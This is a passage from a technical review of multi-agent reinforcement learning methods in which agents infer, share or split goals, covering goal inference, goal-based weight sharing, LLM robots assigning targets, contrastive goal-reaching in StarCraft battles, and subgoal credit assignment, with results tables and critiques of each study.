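Across these two games and a competitive one, agents reached a correct and stable guess in about 60% to 80% of episodes. In the competitive game, agents that received the opponent's true goal still beat agents that inferred it by a large margin.

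The method could go wrong in the landmarks world if the agents specialise. If one agent always drives to landmark 1 when its goal is landmarks 1 and 2, and its partner has the same goal but always drives to landmark 2, the first agent will infer that the partner has a different goal. Specialising would then help the pair succeed but make each agent's goal harder for the other to infer.

### Predicting where a partner is going

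Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024) introduced OMG, one of the methods in the GRILL comparison, in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*. They argue that an agent should predict where others will be several steps ahead, because many sequences of actions lead to the same place. On a grid, for example, six shortest routes lead from (0, 0) to (2, 2).

OMG picks a state from recorded episodes that the other agent reached within a certain number of steps, treats it as the subgoal, and trains a network to predict it from what happened before. It picks the state with the highest value for the learning agent in cooperative games, and the one with the lowest in games with conflicting interests. The subgoal therefore reflects how good or bad a state is for the learning agent as well as the other agent's intentions.

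When Yu and colleagues paired trained agents with unfamiliar partners in a StarCraft battle simulation, the optimistic version of OMG won more often than all the alternatives. The pessimistic version did about as well as an agent with no model of its partners. In a foraging game, OMG scored no higher than methods that predict actions, but it finished in fewer steps because it avoided heading for food that the other agent was about to take. Looking too far ahead hurt performance because the method could then skip important states.

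OMG's partners had fixed policies in these tests. An agent that learns to infer goals while also learning to act has a further problem. If the goal predictor and the policy both start untrained, the early predictions are noise, so the policy learns to ignore them and rarely starts using them again once they improve. The same deadlock can stop agents from learning to use messages. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, ran into this problem with two agents competing for food and avoided it by first training the predictor on games between simple scripted agents.

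They also blanked out the predictions after training to see whether the agent still needed them. On a map with densely placed food, the agent kept its advantage without them. The predictions had mainly made training more stable and did less to guide the trained agent's moves. The same test on GRILL-M would show whether its agent uses what it knows about the teammate after training or only learns better because of it.

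Inference also gets harder in larger groups. With 21 possible goals, an agent with one partner must consider 21 possibilities, while an agent with three partners must consider 9,261 combinations. An observer who doesn't know which agents are working together has many more to consider. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) counts 7,154,784 combinations of teams and goals at each step of its benchmark, and proposes a way to search them without scoring every one.

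### Learning only from agents with the same goal

Agents can also use each other's goals to decide whom to learn from. In Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams*, agents walk through a grid of rooms to their targets. When two agents meet, they tell each other their goals. If the goals match, each agent moves the weights of its own networks slightly towards those of its peers:

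$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i+\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\theta_j.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weights of agent $i$, $K$ is the number of peers, and $\alpha$ is a small number. Several agents can stand on the same square, so each can reach its target without help, and all the goals are therefore individual in the terms used here. Agents with the same goal can pool what they have learned, but they never have to act together.

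The researchers compared five types of agent, A1 to A5, in a 10-by-10 grid. Agents 1 and 2 had the same goal, and agent 3 had a different one. The table shows the average number of steps that each agent took in successful episodes:

| Type | Exchanges weights with | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody | 243 | 178 | 166 |
| A2 | All agents, at any distance | 214 | 223 | 179 |
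| A3 | All agents within range | 219 | 174 | 171 |
| A4 | Agents with the same goal, at any distance | 126 | 101 | 166 |
| A5 | Agents with the same goal within range | 171 | 136 | 166 |

Sharing with everyone helped little and slowed some agents down. Sharing only with an agent that had the same goal cut the steps of agents 1 and 2 by 43% to 48% when they could share at any distance, and by 24% to 30% when they could share only within range. Agent 3 had nobody to share with under A4 or A5, and it did the same as when it learned alone. Individual results vary a lot, with standard deviations of roughly 80 to 115 steps, and the averages exclude episodes in which an agent failed.

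Du and colleagues nevertheless prefer A5. A4 learned fastest, but its performance later declined. A5 overtook it after about 1,300 episodes and kept improving. The researchers describe A4's decline as overfitting. Another way to put it is that constant mixing leaves the two agents with nearly the same network. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, 100 steps of contact would shrink the difference between two agents' networks by about 87%, apart from anything new they learned meanwhile, and one agent's bad habits would quickly spread to the other.

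The result was similar when a fourth agent joined with the same goal as agent 3. Agent 3 took 176 steps under A5, compared with 166 when learning alone, and agent 4 took 101, compared with 87. Du and colleagues suggest that agent 3, the weaker of the two, held agent 4 back. An agent therefore does not always benefit from learning from another with the same goal.

In a 20-by-20 grid with ten agents and two goals, A5 improved the success rate by 20% over A1. This is the only success-rate result the paper quantifies, and it doesn't state whether the 20% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The paper omits a comparison with a central critic on the grounds that its method is fully decentralised. The results show that sharing with the right peers works better than learning alone, but not how close it comes to what centralised training could achieve.

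### Language models that need different goals

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026) studies agents that have to end up with different goals. Two to six simulated robots are placed in a 20-by-20 grid with as many targets as robots. Each robot has to reach its own target, and the team tries to minimise the time until the last robot arrives. Ready-made language models, prompted but not trained further, make the choices, and an ordinary path-finding program moves the robots.

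Every robot has its own copy of the same model and sees the whole map. Each robot ranks the targets, and the robots exchange rankings once. If several choose the same target, each independently names the robot that should get it. If they agree, that robot takes the target and the others move on to their next choice. If they disagree, they wait a step and try once more, and after a second disagreement the program picks a winner at random.

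Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from target G and 5 from target H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. If robot 1 gets it, the team needs 8 steps, but if robot 2 gets it, the team needs only 5. The prompt presents this as a game in which both robots receive the same payoff, with penalties for disagreement:

| | Robot 2 names robot 1 | Robot 2 names itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 names itself** | −8 | −10 |
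| **Robot 1 names robot 2** | −11 | −5 |

An earlier method, from Ismayilov, Meriaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models*, also had robots exchange rankings once but settled conflicts with a fixed rule, such as giving priority to the robot with the lowest number. In this example, that rule would choose the slower solution. Sinishaw and colleagues ran both procedures from the same initial rankings, on 100 maps with five trials each:

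| Model | Conflicts with agreement at the first attempt | Average steps, lowest number wins | Average steps, robots name a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

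Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they named a winner at random, so the figure for Llama 3.1 8B is not far above chance. Naming a winner still reduced the average time for every model, and failed trials across all seven models fell from 37 to 9.

Much of the best models' success comes from their initial rankings. The best possible assignment takes 13.17 steps on average, and a simple greedy method takes 16.11. With Gemma 4 12B, the rankings and the lowest-number rule close 70% of that gap, and naming a winner raises this to 79%. Robots using Qwen2.5-VL agree nearly as often as those using the Gemma models, but their rankings cause more than twice as many conflicts, so they take longer.

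The lowest-number rule is also a weak baseline because it ignores distances. All the robots in a conflict receive the same costs and payoffs, so a short program on each robot could pick the winner with the best payoff, break ties by number, and achieve perfect agreement without a language model. The experiment shows that most of these models can do roughly what such a program would do, an ability that is more useful when nobody can write down the payoffs in advance.

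The way the researchers set up the conflict probably helps too, because the robots can choose different targets by naming the same winner, and language models are better at matching each other's choices than at making different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games against copies of themselves, without communication. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is a game-theoretic benchmark for uncoordinated play, and −1 is the worst result. Several models that scored above 0 when both players had to choose the same action scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different ones. Two copies that reason in the same way tend to make the same choice, and nothing in those games distinguished one copy from the other. The robots have numbers and positions, so both interpret "robot 2 gets it" the same way.

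Two agents with the same cooperative goal in the landmarks world also have to choose differently, since each must go to its own landmark. They could use the same device to name which agent takes which landmark. This device might work less well in larger groups. Of the 11 smaller models also tested on the benchmark in games with four to six players, most scored below 0 in most of the games, and nearly all did when each player had three actions to choose from.

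## Experiments in which the whole team is given one goal

In most research on cooperating agents, the task gives the whole team the same goal, so the agents don't have to choose one and only learn how to achieve it. This corresponds to 100% alignment in the landmarks world. Achieving a shared goal can still be very hard. In one set of StarCraft-style battles, independent PPO agents always shared the goal of defeating the enemy but had a win rate of zero on all five maps.

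### Learning from whatever the team achieves

That result comes from *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for such tasks called independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL). Its goals describe collective outcomes, which the program calculates from all agents' observations. In the battles, the goal is for the enemy units' total health to be 0.

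Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each chooses its actions from its own observation and the team's goal.
2. The program picks a moment from a recorded episode and takes one agent's observation $o$ and action $a$ at that moment.
3. It picks a later moment from the same episode and notes the collective outcome $g$ at that point. Nearer moments are more likely to be picked.
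4. It trains a critic to tell this outcome apart from outcomes taken from elsewhere in the recordings.
5. It adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly for outcomes like $g$.

The critic is a distance:

$$f(o,a,g)=-\lVert \phi(o,a)-\psi(g)\rVert_2.$$

One network, $\phi$, turns the agent's observation and action into a point in an abstract space. Another, $\psi$, turns the outcome into a point in the same space. Training moves the two points together if the outcome followed the action, and apart if it didn't, by minimising

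$$-\log\frac{e^{f(o,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(o,a,g_j)}},$$

where the sum covers the true outcome and the others in the batch. (The full objective also includes the reverse task, matching an outcome to the action that preceded it, and a small penalty.) Suppose an agent shoots, and some time later the enemies have 40 health left. The batch also contains the outcomes 90 and 120. If the agent's point is at distance 1 from the point for 40 and at distance 2 from the others, the critic gives the true outcome a probability of 58%. Training raises this figure.

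After training, $e^{f}$ is proportional to how likely the team is to reach a given outcome after this agent's action, with more weight on reaching it sooner. Each agent can therefore look for actions that tend to precede victory without knowing what its teammates will do.

The team loses most early battles, and a method that learns only from victories learns nothing from these defeats. ICRL relabels each defeat as a success at a different goal. If the team loses with 40 enemy health left, the program treats the episode as a successful example of reducing enemy health to 40. The agents learn to reach outcomes they have already reached, and the networks may generalise from these to reducing enemy health to 0.

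### Tests with a reward only for winning

Nimonkar and colleagues compared ICRL with independent PPO and multi-agent PPO, using five training runs per method. The PPO agents got a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. The table shows the highest average win rate at any point in training, which overstates the final performance of a method that later gets worse.

| Battle | ICRL | Multi-agent PPO | Independent PPO |
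|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 marines (3m) | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 marines against 8 marines (8m) | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side (2s3z) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots (3s_v_5z) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots (6h_v_8z) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

ICRL's win rate on 3m is nearly three times that of multi-agent PPO. The standard deviation of multi-agent PPO's win rate is 49 percentage points, which is what two runs at about 90% and three at zero would give. It seems that multi-agent PPO could learn from a win but had trouble getting the first one.

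Multi-agent PPO did better on two further maps with random units and starting positions, where it ended above ICRL with five agents and below it with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes agents try more things.

They also tested MASER and LAGMA, two methods designed for rare rewards, on 2s3z, and both had win rates near zero. The researchers write that ICRL reached a 60% win rate by 5 million steps, but a table in their appendix gives 33% at that point and 82% at 8 million. Even 33% is far above the win rates of the other two methods.

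Relabelling alone doesn't explain ICRL's success. The researchers kept it and changed how the agents learned from the relabelled episodes on 2s3z:

| How the agents learn | Win rate after 8 million steps |
|---|---|
| ICRL | 82% |
| Imitating the actions that preceded an outcome | 38% |
| ICRL with one network in place of $\phi$ and $\psi$ | 31% |
| A version of that single network that learns partly from its own predictions | 16% |
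| Ordinary value learning | 0% |

Full training runs lasted 50 million steps, so some of these variants might have caught up later. Adding random noise to multi-agent PPO's actions or network weights, or rewarding it for varied actions, never led to a win.

Nimonkar and colleagues describe ICRL's agents as exploring in a directed way before they have ever won. The agents first fled to the edge of the map, then learned to stand and shoot, and later to concentrate their fire. The researchers say several of these strategies appeared before the first victory, which they place at about 2 million steps. But their figures show an average win rate of 8% after 1 million steps, so at least some runs had already won by then.

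ICRL also gets information about enemy health, which the PPO agents' reward leaves out. This information shows how much damage a team has done even when it loses. ICRL did even better when it was given a complete example of a winning state instead of the health total. Designers therefore don't have to single out enemy health, but the complete state still includes it.

Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) gave PPO a fairer test in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* by rewarding it for partial progress. They also tested a method that combines ICRL's kind of critic with PPO's way of updating the policy. On six StarCraft-style tasks, with ten training runs per task, the combination scored 0.956 and their rerun of ICRL scored 0.840. Independent PPO with hand-designed rewards for partial progress matched the combination, so it also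 beat ICRL. ICRL's large lead over PPO therefore depends on rewarding PPO only for winning.

### What remains hard

In the robot tests by Nimonkar and colleagues, several agents control one body. In the ant, for example, each of four agents controls one leg. All four get the same target position, drawn at random from within 10 metres, and the score is the number of steps out of 1,000 that the robot spends within half a metre of it.

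| Robot | ICRL | Independent PPO | One contrastive learner for the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 271 | 7 | 235 |
| Half-cheetah | 902 | 0 | 903 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Splitting the body led to earlier success on two of the three robots, perhaps because each agent has fewer joints to search over. But the final scores for the half-cheetah are the same, the margins for the ant overlap, and the humanoid hardly ever reaches its target.

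Osman and colleagues show how the difficulty grows with the team. In Connector, each agent has to draw a path to its own target on a grid without getting blocked by the others' paths. The larger grids have more agents but roughly the same space per agent:

| Grid | Agents | Win rate, contrastive PPO | Win rate, independent PPO with designed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 3 | About 91% | About 91% |
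| 10 by 10 | 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 23 | 10.7% | 0.6% |

If a win requires every agent to connect, the win rate should fall somewhat as agents are added, because more of them can fail. But if each agent were as reliable as on the smallest grid and failures were independent, 23 agents would still win 49% of the time. The actual rate is much lower, so each agent's task also gets harder on the larger grids, where paths are longer and there are more other paths to avoid.

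Exploration can also disrupt a team that agrees on its goal. Designers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but an agent that pursues it may ruin what its teammates are doing. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, tested such bonuses with eight agents that had to pass through a narrow corridor from both ends. A bonus weight of 0.1 helped, but weights of 0.02 and 1 gave worse results. Their method avoids having to tune the weight by holding the bonus back when a move seems likely to lower the team's performance. It did well across their tasks, but they didn't compare it with ICRL.

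ICRL's agents share policy and critic networks as well as a goal, so each learns from everyone's experience. Training is not fully decentralised, because the program needs all the agents' observations to calculate the collective outcome, even though each agent acts only on its own. The two agents in the landmarks world can divide labour by developing different habits because they have separate networks, but agents that share a network can behave differently only if their observations differ.

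Nimonkar and colleagues looked for such differences by hiding each unit's type. Win rates fell, reaching 0% on 2s3z when the researchers hid all the types. This fits the idea that agents use unit types to divide the work, but the researchers suspect that the drop to zero came from inputs unlike any in the network's training.

### Splitting a team goal among the agents

An agent given only a team goal still has to work out its own part, so some methods give each agent a subgoal. In *MASER*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022) choose these subgoals from recorded experience by their estimated value to both the agent and the team. Each agent then gets an extra reward for approaching its subgoal. MASER trains the agents centrally, and it outperformed competing methods on StarCraft when it was new.

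Its near-zero result on 2s3z came from a harder version of the task than the original tests, which also rewarded events during a battle, such as the death of an enemy. If the agents never win and nothing else earns a reward, all the estimated values stay close to zero, and the agents can learn little from them about which subgoals are useful.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the goal according to what each agent can influence. Their method, ISA, treats the state as a list of numbers, such as positions and health. It first lets the agents act at random and measures

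$$I(\Delta s^k;\,a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

which is how much knowing whether agent $i$ took action $a_i$ reduces the uncertainty about the change in number $k$, given the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$. If the result is above 0.3, the action counts as influencing that number. This stage takes 2,000 to 10,000 steps of experience.

The agents then explore until they win once, receiving a bonus for reaching unfamiliar values of the state numbers they can influence. The winning state becomes the team goal, and each agent's own goal is the part of that state it can influence. With three marines, the state has 48 numbers, and an agent's goal covers its own position and the enemies' health.

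ISA divides this goal further into a common part, which all agents can influence, and the rest. Agent $i$'s reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

$$c_i\left[d(s_c,g_c)-d(s'_c,g_c)\right]+\alpha\left[d(s_i,g_i)-d(s'_i,g_i)\right].$$

Here $d$ measures distance to the goal, the subscript $c$ marks the common part, and the subscript $i$ marks the rest of the agent's goal. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if the agent's action can influence the common part and 0 otherwise. If enemy health falls while one agent shoots and another walks, only the shooter gets credit. This rule is explicit, whereas CM3 has to learn its credit function with a network.

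However, the rule can still credit an agent that did nothing. If two of three agents can open a door, the door isn't in the common part but in the rest of both agents' goals, so when one opens it, the other gets the same credit. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0 or 0.2, which limits this undeserved credit but also limits what agents learn from the rest of their goals.

Subgoals made this way can't conflict, because they all come from one state that the team has actually reached. They can also determine which agent goes where. For example, if agents win by covering several landmarks, the winning state includes which agent stood on which landmark. Each agent's goal is then the landmark it covered in that state, which works as long as the landmarks don't move.

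Han and colleagues ran ISA five times on each of eight tasks. In the StarCraft tasks, teams received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. On the map 2s_vs_1sc, ISA improved on the strongest alternative by 56% after 1.6 million steps. It also learned several tasks that the other methods, including MASER, did not. ISA failed too when the researchers removed its measure of influence. When they kept that measure but no longer divided each goal into two parts, ISA learned more slowly and less stably.

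ISA uses information about the whole state during training, and the team has to win once before it has any goal to split, whereas ICRL can start learning from defeats. None of these studies compares the two directly.

### Imagining a common goal

A team can also get new common goals during an episode. In *Reaching Consensus in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Goal Imagination*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a generative model to produce states that the team might reach a few steps later. A critic rates these candidates, and the highest-rated one becomes the goal for all agents. Each agent then gets a small extra reward for moving towards its own position in that state.

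In what Wang and colleagues call consensus, a central module uses the full state of the world to pick the goal, which keeps changing. The agents don't negotiate, so unlike the messages in the goal-coordination game, this method doesn't show that agents can reach agreement by themselves.

The method beat all its competitors in four small particle worlds, averaged over 32 runs, and beat PPO in simulated football with three to five players per side. The most informative test varied the number of candidate goals. With only one candidate, the agents still shared a goal but did no better than the same learning algorithm without goals. Performance rose as the critic had more candidates to choose from, so the benefit came from sharing a good goal. Goals too few or too many steps ahead worked less well.

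Agents can also share an overall aim but weight its parts differently. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) trained teams to complete a task while saving energy. In one version, every agent learned with the team's fixed weights for the two objectives. In another, each agent learned its own weights and could change them from moment to moment, but the researchers still judged the team by the fixed ones. Individual weights improved the main measure, which reflects the quality and range of the trade-offs found, by 0.4% to 1.6% across four tasks, but such small gains are uncertain with three runs per task. Agents lost little by sharing the same weights, at least in these tasks.

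### What a shared goal can isolate

A shared goal removes the problem of choosing compatible goals, so the experimenter can see how well a method handles exploration, credit assignment and the division of labour. Measuring how much having to choose goals hurts performance requires a second group, with the same agents in the same world but separately drawn goals. Nisioti and colleagues included such a group, but the studies in this section didn't, so they can't show how much their teams gained from having the same goal.

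ICRL would be a good candidate for this comparison because relabelling might make infeasible episodes useful. Suppose two agents in the landmarks world have the goals 110000 and 001100, and they end up on landmarks 1 and 3. Both fail, but the program could relabel the episode as a success for 101000. The agents would then get much more practice at cooperative goals, though some noise would remain.

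Scores from the two sets of experiments measure different things:

| | Landmarks world, six landmarks | ICRL's main StarCraft tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 21, with new ones each episode | One, always the same |
| Team | 2 agents with separate networks | 3 to 8 agents with shared networks |
| Reward for PPO agents | Each agent's own | The team's, only for winning |
| Score | Average reward at the end of training | Highest win rate during training |

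Independent PPO scores 0.83 in the landmarks world, where goals often clash, and 0 in the StarCraft battles, where they never do. An untrained agent can reach a landmark by driving around at random, but an untrained team almost never wins a battle by acting at random, so the lower score doesn't mean that sharing a goal hurts.
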